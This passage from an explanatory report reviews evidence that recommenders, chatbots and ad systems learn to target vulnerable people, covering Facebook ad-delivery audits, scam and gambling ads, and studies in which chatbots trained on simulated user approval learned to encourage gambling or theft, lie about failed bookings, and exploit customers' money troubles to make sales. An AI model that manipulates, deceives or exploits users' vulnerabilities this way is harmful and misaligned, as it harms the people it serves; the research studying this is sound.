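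Another proposal is to score recommendations against a fixed model of the user's original tastes, so that the recommender gets no reward for changing them. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes. Researchers have also tried to separate preference changes the recommender causes from natural ones, so that they can penalize only the changes it causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans considered that work unfinished in 2023.

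The diagram shows only that a system could learn to manipulate. The same arrows exist when a recommender introduces someone to birdwatching and they come to love it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a recommender exploits this possibility only if it behaves differently from one trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world, but no platform can switch off its influence on real users to make the comparison.

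### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Chatbot companies can also train on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens if a few users approve of harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose safety training made it behave almost entirely acceptably. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

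In the main experiment, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about one of twelve problems, including gambling, eating, drinking and overspending. Williams and colleagues called some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The other users rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. In one example, a trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets.

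The harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of such users in the training data matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. The same applies to the gambling example in the previous section, because a larger platform can detect a rarer pattern.

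The researchers specified that gameable users would reward harmful replies, but did not tell the chatbot to give such replies or whom to give them to. However, each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Because the profiles labelled the vulnerable users, the 2% result falls short of learned targeting.

Follow-up tests in the paper's appendix removed that label. In one, the only difference was that gameable users' favourite colour was red and other users' was blue. The chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, both groups began with identical messages and profiles, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared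 with 20% of those with other users.

The identical-message test is the strongest evidence that the chatbot discovered the vulnerable group on its own, but half of the users in the test were gameable. If the same rates held with 2% gameable, 1,000 conversations would include 15 harmful ones with gameable users and 196 with other users. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users, because harmful replies earn less reward on average when fewer users reward them. They did not show that a chatbot can pick out a 2% minority without an obvious cue.

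The harm did not require long-term planning. The therapy conversations in the main experiment lasted a single turn, and training over up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. This fits the argument that a one-step system can exploit a weakness without an incentive to deepen it. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

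Standard tests did not detect the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Mixing general safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but chatbots could still learn extreme behaviour from borderline replies that passed the filter. In a separate ticket-booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

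### What later studies changed

A follow-up found that such training does not always lead to exploitation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models in three situations adapted from Williams and colleagues, where half of the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmful the replies were to gameable users than to others. Larger models had a smaller gap in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but a larger one when a general chatbot advised people who were considering a harmful habit for the first time (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

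The difference came partly from how the models could recognize gameable users. In the therapy setting, profiles described these users as easily persuaded, and the larger models responded cautiously. In the advice setting, the only sign was a more approval-seeking writing style, which larger models were better at noticing and exploiting. When the chatbot was told that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more, but the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only when both groups of users also wrote in the same style. This is relevant to recommenders because they have to rely on proxies to recognize such users.

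Earlier safety training also mattered. Two models without it, each with about seven billion parameters, exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of that size exploited these users little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues' training method compares five replies to the same message, so it can strengthen only what a model already tends to say. Williams and colleagues' method picks the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so it can select a rare harmful reply. A system that only predicts clicks has no comparable safety training to discourage exploitation.

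Asking the user a question also raised ratings in the two advice settings, so harmful replies were not the only way to earn a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the reward permitted harm but did not require it. An engagement optimizer may also have harmless ways to hold people's attention, and which of them it learns depends on the alternatives available.

Language models can also use a vulnerability without any training on users' reactions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed 15 models to promote an option they would not otherwise recommend. One simulated airline customer, choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, mentioned that money was extremely tight. A model told to promote the voucher cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it. Fourteen models promoted the assigned option, and 12 of them used customers'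 distress or money troubles to do so.

The operator told the models to make a sale but did not specify how. Under a plain instruction to sell, the nine open models exploited customers who mentioned financial strain more often than those who said money was no problem, by 10.4 percentage points. For emotional distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject slightly less often than those who claimed to know it well. However, the customers stated their difficulties outright, so the models did not have to infer anything from behaviour.

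### How far this carries over to feeds

Only Dezfouli and colleagues tested real people, and they did not look for a vulnerable group. The other studies included users who were easier to exploit, but simulated them. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users would be very expensive and might be unethical.

Simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones. A language model instructed to reward harmful encouragement will do so fairly reliably, whereas a person with a gambling problem may enjoy a betting tip one day and block the sender the next. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) say in *SimAI* that existing simulators largely overlook the psychological mechanisms behind behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion requires only a small fraction of real users to reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but those users must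 also do so consistently enough for a system to learn from them.

Simulations also provide little evidence about whether manipulation works on people. Jiang and colleagues report that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. The study covered public policy, finance and health.

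The tasks were also short, and little was at stake. Dezfouli's players made at most a few hundred choices, for cents, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's readers saw 30 posts and could not leave. A real feed can influence someone over months, but in that time the person can also notice, lose interest or delete the app.

The systems in these experiments had few moves and a lot of control. Dezfouli's adversaries chose among two to five moves and decided what happened to the player in every round. A recommender has hundreds of candidates for each slot, which makes the effect of any one item harder to detect, and it doesn't control the rest of the person's day. It also has to choose from existing videos and ads, whereas a chatbot can write a message to suit the person.

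Platforms have one advantage over the experimenters because they can keep retraining on the responses of the people they are already influencing. Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained their adversaries on a network fitted to ordinary play, which may predict choices badly once an adversary is steering the player. In the bandit task, the adversary led the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time but real people only 70%, though differences between the volunteers whose play was used to fit the network and those who faced the adversary may also explain the gap.

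## Ad experiments with neutral targeting

Outsiders cannot inspect the software that delivers ads on Facebook, but anyone can buy an ad and receive a report on who saw it. Researchers have used such purchases to study commercial platforms without the simulated users and small stakes of laboratory experiments. Their ads offered things like jobs, make-up and college courses, and the reports counted men and women but did not identify gamblers or depressed people. The experiments therefore test whether a delivery system favours some groups when the advertiser has not specified them, which it would have to do to single out vulnerable people on its own.

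### Two ads, one audience

An ad may reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to its content, such as more men being online that afternoon or other companies bidding heavily for women. To rule out these explanations, researchers run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and change only the content. The time of day and rival bids then affect both ads alike. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit Ali and colleagues with developing this paired-ad method in 2019.

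What counts is the difference between the two ads, not how far either is from an even split. If both reach audiences that are 60% Black, the platform has treated them equally. Let s₁ and s₂ be a group's share of the people who saw each ad, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, and s the group's share across both ads. The usual test is

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

which measures the gap against the variation expected from chance. With 1,500 viewers per ad and two groups of similar size, chance alone produces a gap of more than three percentage points in a given direction about one time in twenty.

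Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some media markets, such as Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte. Facebook does report where viewers are, so a view in Charlotte indicated a Black viewer. A second audience with the regions reversed can separate the effect of race from the effect of place.

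### What changed the audience in 2019

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and first tested the effect of price. Lambrecht and Tucker had found that an ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click on it, and suggested that women cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The lowest budgets reached an audience of over 55% men, and the highest reached one of under 45%. Since the ad's content never changed, this skew came from the market for viewers rather than a prediction about who would like the ad.

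The researchers then held the budget constant and varied the content. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 80% male in some runs, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female. Both ads were open to adults of either sex. To find out which part mattered, they removed everything but the website link. The bodybuilding ad's audience was then 48% male and the cosmetics ad's 40%. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the large gap.

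More realistic ads produced skew by race as well. The figures for jobs are the most extreme the researchers found.

| Ad | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Best albums of the year, all genres | 45% white |
| Best country albums | 80% white |
| Best hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 72% white, 90% male |
| Jobs with taxi companies | 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% female |
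| Cheap houses for sale | 51% Black |
| Luxury rentals | over 72% Black |

Ali and colleagues caution that these results describe their own ads, not all ads for lumberjack jobs. The racial figures for jobs are also less reliable because the researchers sent the job ads to a single audience, in which all the white voters lived in one set of markets and all the Black voters in another. They ran the housing ads a second time with the regions swapped, but didn't do this for the job ads. If people around Charlotte are more interested in driving taxis, whatever their race, the difference would look racial. The figures for men and women don't have this problem, because Facebook reports sex directly.

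### Pictures that only software could see

A platform could arrive at a skewed audience by showing a new ad to a mixed group and following the early clicks, or by analysing the ad beforehand and predicting who will respond. Ali and colleagues noticed that the skew was present from the start of a campaign. When they swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women in the audience reversed within an hour, although neither sex had noticeably changed how often it clicked.

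To separate the two explanations, the researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The files still contained the pictures, but people saw a white square, which the researchers confirmed by sending the ads to themselves. All the ads had the same text and link, and the researchers also ran ads with truly blank images.

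Among users selected by random phone number, men made up 43% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and 39% for the invisible "female" pictures. The blank images fell in between. With default targeting across the United States, the shares of men rose to about 60% and 45%. In both cases, the invisible pictures reached nearly the same audiences as the visible ones.

Viewers' reactions cannot explain this gap, since everyone saw the same white square. Facebook's software must have classified the image files automatically and used the result to choose the audience. The test does not show how the software came to link certain pictures with men, but it probably learned this from earlier responses to similar pictures, since Facebook's models learn from past behaviour. If so, an ad can reach a skewed audience before anyone has clicked on it, and a new casino ad could go to the same kinds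 of people as older ones.

The gap also grew from 4 to about 15 percentage points when the audience expanded from hundreds of thousands of people to the whole country. Ali and colleagues had expected this because a larger audience gives the system more people to choose from. They warned that restricting advertisers' targeting options could push them towards larger audiences, which would give the delivery system more influence over who sees the ads. Meta's Advantage+ tools have since moved advertising towards larger audiences for commercial reasons.

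### Equal qualifications, unequal audiences

A lumberjack job ad may be shown to more men because more men are qualified for the job, and US law allows employers to prefer qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ruled out this explanation by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications at employers with different workforces.

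One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for Domino's, the pizza chain, where 98% of drivers were men, and for Instacart, which delivers groceries, where more than half were women. A second pair sought software engineers for the chipmaker Nvidia, whose technical staff was by one estimate 14% female, and for Netflix, where the figure was 35%. The third pair sought sales staff for a jeweller and a car dealer. The pictures showed logos or offices instead of people. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021.

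On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. It is very unlikely that an engineer wrote a rule to show ads for pizza delivery jobs to men and ads for grocery delivery jobs to women. The system almost certainly learned the difference from data about who already worked for these companies or responded to them.

The first ads used the "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to apply. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, under which it shows the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine comparisons remained significant. Choosing the conversion objective therefore seems to skew the audience more, though the audience is not neutral under the reach objective either.

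LinkedIn showed no significant skew in eight of the nine comparisons and a barely significant skew in the ninth. This suggests that ads can be optimized without strong skew. However, the LinkedIn tests were small, and LinkedIn withheld many viewers' locations, which the researchers needed to infer the viewers' sex. In one run, women made up 49% of the known views of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. With about 450 known views of each ad, a gap had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant, so the study may have missed a moderate skew on LinkedIn.

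The Facebook result is also relevant to groups that a platform has no label for. In March 2019, Facebook settled several civil-rights lawsuits and agreed to stop its algorithm from considering sex and age when finding audiences for job ads. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that men still made up 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw a later ad for drivers, although the company hiring them had no preference. A single ad cannot rule out other causes, but Imana and colleagues' paired ads also ran after the settlement, and the researchers had declared them to be job ads. If Facebook's restriction covered ad delivery as well as audience selection, the system must have used proxies to distinguish men from women, as it would have to do to identify gamblers without a label for them.

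### When the offer itself may be harmful

The concern with lumber job ads is that some people never see them, but with vulnerable people it is usually that they will see too many harmful offers. Among these experiments, the closest case is ads for for-profit colleges in the United States. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) cites studies which found that students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

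The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities, all of which admitted about half or more of their applicants and taught part-time degrees online. They targeted the ads at equal numbers of Black and white voters in North Carolina between April 2023 and April 2024, and this time repeated every test with the regions reversed. With plain pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black viewers in all six tests, significantly so in five. The gaps grew with pictures of students like those in the colleges' own ads, rising from 7 to 11 percentage points for one pair.

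They then advertised three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. The audiences for all three ads had a larger share of Black viewers than the audiences for the public universities' ads, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University's.

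Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta's system gives Black users a higher relevance score for these colleges because other Black users have responded to them, or because similar colleges have targeted such users before. They could not test this without access to the scores. If the second explanation is right, the system can learn from one advertiser's deliberate targeting and apply it to ads from another that didn't choose it. Similarly, if gambling companies had spent years uploading lists of their heaviest customers, a delivery system could learn to target heavy gamblers for other advertisers.

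The colleges in each pair also differed in ways the researchers could not fully control, such as name recognition. The researchers did not record who enrolled or what happened to them. The study also cannot show whether people clicked because they were short of money or had few other options, which would have brought the case close to exploitation.

### Replications and official findings up to 2026

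The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook job ads in the UK in 2021 without targeting by sex. The audience for its mechanic ad was 96% men, and the audience for its nursery nurse ad was 95% women. In 2022 and 2023, it ran ads for real vacancies in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Some of the gap may reflect who is qualified, since these jobs require different training, and only the matched pairs rule that out.

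The later tests led to two official findings against Meta. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on complaints under Dutch equal-treatment law, found that Facebook's delivery of job ads was indirect sex discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one sex at a disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute held that the experiments created a presumption of discrimination that Meta had not rebutted, and that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. CNN's Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the ruling is not legally binding. She quotes the institute's statement that Meta had acknowledged that a user's gender "can be part of the algorithm." The skew in Europe may therefore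 have depended partly on a recorded label, so it is weaker evidence than the American results about unlabelled conditions.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog gave Meta three months to report what it would do. In the longer version of the story carried by LexisNexis, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

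Skew also appears outside Meta. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. The agency ran an ordinary campaign, not a paired experiment, so competition for female users or a difference in who searched for business advice could explain the skew. Google also had no gender label for some users. Corpus and Koenecke note that these users are more likely to be poor, because poor people tend to leave fewer traces online, so an audit based on a platform's own labels can miss some of the people it is most important to include.

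The 2019 figures for job and housing ads are out of date in the United States because Meta now uses its Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing, job and credit ads. The system does not cover ads for education or gambling. Meta's newer delivery models could make skew stronger or weaker.

### From sex and race to vulnerability

The experiments show that a commercial delivery system can favour a group the advertiser did not request, for reasons other than price or timing. Learning from data is the only plausible explanation for the matched job ads. These results make learned targeting of vulnerable people more credible than simulations alone could, because the same kind of system also delivers ads for casinos and diets.

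Findings about sex do not easily extend to addiction. Men and women each make up about half of the population, and their recorded behavior differs in many ways, so a system has plenty of data from which to learn what each group responds to. People with a gambling problem are a small minority, and their habits overlap with those of enthusiastic sports fans. None of these experiments shows that Meta's system can find a group so small and hard to distinguish.

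Ad reports would not reveal whether an ad was targeting vulnerable people, because they break an audience down by age, sex and location, not by health. In the invented example of the late-night gambling ad, people at risk were twelve times as likely as others to receive the ad. If 70% of the people at risk and half of everyone else were men, and men and women within each group were equally likely to stay up late, the gambling ad's audience would be 52% men and the running-shoe ad's 50%. An auditor who saw only those figures would have little reason to suspect that the gambling ad was going disproportionately to people at risk.

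The method used to infer race could in principle work for any condition. To study problem gambling, for example, a researcher would need a list of people with a gambling problem in one region and a comparable list of people without one in another. No public list records gambling problems the way voter rolls record race, and uploading patients' names to an advertising platform would disclose their condition. Researchers have instead studied harmful ads by recruiting a panel of users and recording the ads they saw.

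Even a perfect breakdown of ad delivery by diagnosis would not show whether users were being exploited. Corpus and Koenecke point out that groups differ in how often they engage with ads, so delivery would be unequal even if every prediction were accurate. Unequal delivery can be harmless, as when country fans receive ads for country albums. If people with depression received more ads for sleeping aids, the paired design could establish that the platform's choices caused the difference, but not whether the ads reached them because depression had weakened their judgement or because they slept badly and wanted help.

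## Scam, clickbait and gambling ads in real users' feeds

In the paired experiments, researchers wrote the ads themselves. To learn who receives the scams, casino offers and weight-loss schemes that real advertisers pay for, they need records of what people saw. These records come from volunteers who let researchers log their ads, public ad libraries that EU law requires platforms to keep, and company documents that have reached journalists or courts. The records cover far more harmful material than the experiments did, but they rarely include information about the viewer's health.

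### A panel of 132 Facebook users

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) paid Americans to install a browser extension that copied the ads in their news feeds. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers enrolled 184 people and analysed data from the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not record the ads they saw on their phones.

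The extension saved each ad along with Facebook's explanation of why the person was seeing it, which describes the audience the advertiser chose. Annotators sorted a random sample of 32,587 ads by hand. They visited the advertiser's website and read customer reviews to decide whether an ad was deceptive.

Every month, participants said which of the ads shown to them they disliked and why. They disliked about half of the ads in three categories: clickbait, deceptive ads (such as offers of guaranteed monthly income), and ads for things Facebook appears to prohibit, such as unsafe dietary supplements. They disliked 44% of ads on subjects that Facebook treats as sensitive, compared with 29% of ads for everyday products. Ali and colleagues call all of these categories except everyday products "problematic". Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw.

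More than two-thirds of the sensitive ads were for financial products, ranging from high-interest loans to ordinary savings accounts. The rest were for gambling, alcohol, weight loss and online mental health prescriptions, the products most likely to harm someone with a matching vulnerability. This group contained only 631 ads, or 2% of the sample.

### When the advertiser excludes nobody

Advertisers can cause unequal exposure through the audiences they choose. In the panel, they included older people in the audiences of ads for clickbait, deceptive offers and financial products more often than in those of everyday ads. To exclude this influence, Ali and colleagues separately analysed the ads with default targeting, which made up 21% of the total. These ads could be shown to any of the 267 million adult users in the United States, so every participant could have seen them.

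For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of these ads that was problematic. Someone who saw 100 ads with default targeting, including four clickbait ads, would have a clickbait share of 4%. Unlike a count, a share doesn't rise just because someone spends more time on Facebook. The researchers then estimated how the share differed between participants born before 1980 and younger ones, adjusting for sex, race and education. The table shows the differences in percentage points and marks statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

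| Type of ad | Older participants' extra share, all ads | Older participants' extra share, default targeting only |
|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | +5.1* | +7.7* |
| Clickbait | +1.7* | +4.1* |
| Deceptive | +1.1* | +1.1 |
| Sensitive, financial | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Sensitive, other (gambling, alcohol, weight loss) | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Potentially prohibited | −0.3* | −0.3 |

The skew towards older people therefore persisted when advertisers had excluded nobody. Its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7-point difference runs from 2 to 13 points. Clickbait accounts for just over half of the difference. Most of the rest comes from financial ads, but the difference for those ads could be due to chance, and some of them offered useful products.

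The evidence about scams is weaker. Older participants saw 1.1 points more deceptive ads in both analyses, but the analysis of ads with default targeting included fewer ads, so its estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Among ads with default targeting, Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads, which Ali and colleagues attribute to Facebook's delivery system. But only 16 of the 132 participants were Hispanic, so a few heavily exposed people could have produced the difference. The analysis also made 36 comparisons without correcting for their number, and about two would appear significant by chance.

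Ali and colleagues also conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. The difference was 1.3 points among all ads and 1.1 points among ads with default targeting. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same, so they are weak evidence that the advertisers were responsible.

When advertisers use default targeting, their choice of audience can't explain the skew, but auction prices still could, because older people may be cheaper to reach. Ali and colleagues had no data on advertisers' budgets. They respond to the price objection by noting that they compared shares of each person's ads instead of totals, but a cheaper audience would also see a larger share of ads from low bidders. The paired-ad experiments controlled for prices but used the researchers' own ads, while the panel recorded real ads without that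 control. Together, the experiments and the panel make it likely that Facebook's predictions caused at least part of the skew.

Age is also only a rough proxy for vulnerability. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that older people may be more susceptible to clickbait, but they did not measure how susceptible their participants were or whether they clicked. A retired person may receive more celebrity gossip because they enjoy it, just as a cyclist receives ads for bicycles.

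### Gambling, alcohol and weight-loss ads

The category closest to the hypothesis showed no significant difference by age when advertisers used default targeting. This is weak evidence either way. If a fifth of the 631 ads had default targeting, as among ads overall, there were about 130, or one per participant. The category also combines products that appeal to different people. The study found no significant difference by sex either, but betting ads shown mostly to men and weight-loss ads shown mostly to women could cancel each other out.

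Better targeting of problem gamblers would not necessarily produce a skew towards older people either, since in some countries young men are most at risk. Ali and colleagues say they did not examine how gambling ads were distributed among people with gambling addictions.

Advertisers played a larger part in this category. The median ad could be shown to about 50 million people, compared with 118 million for everyday ads, and as many as a quarter of the ads used lookalike audiences, which Facebook builds by finding people similar to those on an advertiser's list. If a casino uploads a list of its thousand biggest spenders and a third of them cannot stop gambling, Facebook may pick out habits typical of compulsive play, even though neither company has mentioned addiction.

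Outsiders can see that an ad used a lookalike audience but not who was on the advertiser's original list. An analysis restricted to default targeting excludes these ads, even though the platform's ability to recognize similar people matters most for them. The study can therefore isolate the platform's role only when the advertiser gave it no examples of people to target.

### A few people saw most of the scams

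Deceptive ads were concentrated among fewer participants than everyday ads. Ali and colleagues report that 36 of the 132 participants received 80% of deceptive impressions, an impression being one appearance of an ad on someone's screen. For everyday ads, 80% of impressions went to 60 participants.

The figure of 60 reflects how much more some people use Facebook than others, so only the concentration beyond it needs explaining. Some of that would arise by chance, because the sample contained only 542 deceptive ads, about four per participant. Scammers' targeting choices could also have contributed. The remaining possibility is that the system kept sending scams to people who had responded to earlier ones. The panel data cannot confirm this, but internal Meta documents describe that process.

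### What Meta's documents say about people who click

In November 2025, Reuters published a report by Jeff Horwitz based on internal Meta documents (the full report is on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, a person who clicks on one scam ad will probably see more of them, because Meta's personalization system tries to match ads to people's interests.

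An invented example shows how quickly such a system could sort people. Suppose 2% of users click on 10% of the scam ads they see, and everyone else clicks on 0.5%. The system would predict a click rate of 0.69% for a new user. If that user clicks on the first scam ad, the probability that they belong to the more responsive 2% rises to 29%, and their predicted click rate rises to 3.3%. A similar ad can then beat competing ads worth almost five times as much as those it could beat before. If the user also clicks on the second scam ad, the probability that they belong to the more responsive group rises to 89%.

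This is the feedback loop that the hypothesis predicts. When a person responds to a harmful item, the system predicts a higher chance that they will respond to similar items and shows them more, without anyone having labelled the person as gullible. The system doesn't need a proxy such as late-night use, because the platform records clicks on the scams themselves. The documents are also stronger evidence than an outsider's inference, because they come from the company that runs the system.

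The documents don't show who clicks on scam ads or why. People may click because they are lonely, confused or desperate for money, or because they are curious, want to check whether an offer is genuine, or touched the screen by accident. In the invented example, 71% of the people who click on their first scam ad belong to the less responsive group. Reuters does not break down clickers by age, health or earlier losses to fraud, or say how many additional scam ads a click leads to. The documents therefore support the claim that the system learns to target people who respond to scams, but they don't establish exploitation, because they don't show that a vulnerability made those people respond.

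Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach. He called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. His quoted replies do not address the claim that people who click on scam ads are shown more of them.

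Meta also changed the auction. According to the documents, it banned advertisers only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. From 2024, it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, a measure called "penalty bids" in the documents. Stone said that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

Such a penalty could reduce scam ads overall while still exposing the people most likely to click on them. Suppose a scammer bids $1 per click against a rival ad worth 2 cents per showing. The scam ad wins for anyone whose predicted click rate is above 2%. If the penalty halves the value of the scammer's bid, the threshold rises to 4%, so someone at 3% no longer sees the ad but someone at 10% still does. A drop in scam reports wouldn't rule this out, because it doesn't show which users still see the ads.

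How much the loop matters also depends on how many scam ads enter the system. A second Reuters report, from December 2025, describes a Meta team that worked on fraud by advertisers in China. In the second half of 2024, scams and other banned content fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The episode suggests that a platform can greatly reduce exposure to scams by removing advertisers, without changing how it predicts clicks.

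### Gambling ads in Ireland

Public ad libraries cover all users of a platform instead of a few volunteers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Meta has to report the age and sex of the people each ad reached in each member state. In *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used these reports to study Ireland. In January and February 2025, they looked up the 88 companies licensed to take remote bets there. Of these, 24 had ads in the library, and the researchers recorded up to 20 of each company's most recent ads, 411 in all. Ireland had passed a law in October 2024 limiting such ads to people who opt in, but it had not yet taken effect.

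The ads reached 12.7 million men and 5.5 million women, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Ireland has about 5.15 million inhabitants, so these totals count many people repeatedly, once for each ad that reached them. The advertisers had aimed 22% of the ads at men only and none at women only.

The men-only ads, which reached 1.7 million men, explain part of the gap. The other 320 ads reached 11 million men and 5.5 million women, a ratio of 2.0. In a University of Cambridge press release, Petrovskaya said that ads set to reach all genders "still reached that very vulnerable group of young men."

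Petrovskaya and colleagues consider this a sign that Meta's delivery algorithms favour men. The paired-ad results make that plausible, but the library cannot establish it. The researchers recorded advertisers' age and sex settings, but an advertiser could still have targeted an ad open to both sexes using a list of existing customers or an interest such as football. They also had no ordinary ads from the same period for comparison. If women cost more to reach in Ireland, an ad for toothpaste might have reached more men too.

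The figures are approximate. Two people copied the reach numbers from the library by hand, but they disagreed too often to meet the study's standard in any of three rounds. The first author then checked the whole dataset against screenshots. Not every ad simply invited people to bet. The ad that reached the most accounts, 1.3 million, described the bookmaker Betfair's safer gambling tools alongside footage of gambling.

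### Why a skew towards men says little about addiction

Among Irish people aged 25 to 34, 1.3% of men and 0.2% of women have a gambling problem, according to a national survey cited by Petrovskaya and colleagues. An ad that reached equal numbers of men and women of that age would therefore have an audience in which

(1.3% + 0.2%) / 2 = 0.75%

had a gambling problem. If the ad reached 2.3 men for every woman, but otherwise chose people at random, the share would be

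(2.3 × 1.3% + 1 × 0.2%) / 3.3 = 0.97%.

At this age, the ads' actual audience had 2.7 men for every woman, which implies that 1.0% of the audience had a gambling problem. That skew makes people with a gambling problem about 1.3 times as likely as others to see the ads, compared with twelve times in the earlier example of the late-night habit. Even if only men could see an ad, just 1.3% of its audience would have a gambling problem.

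A system could also target addiction strongly without changing these totals much. If men with a gambling problem were twice as likely as other men to see each ad, the number of men reached would rise by only 1.3%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between ads. The Irish data therefore fit both a system that detects only an interest in sport among young men and one that singles out people who cannot stop betting.

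To tell these apart, researchers would have to know which users have a gambling problem and which ads each user saw. Petrovskaya and colleagues write that earlier studies of exposure to gambling ads relied mainly on people's own reports, and cite a review in which most of 19 studies of young people did so. They also cite a 2016 study in which gamblers with moderate or severe problems were more likely than others to say that promotions on social media had made them gamble more. Self-reports are useful evidence of harm but a poor measure of exposure, because someone who is trying to stop may notice and remember every betting ad, while someone with no interest in gambling may scroll past the same number and forget them.

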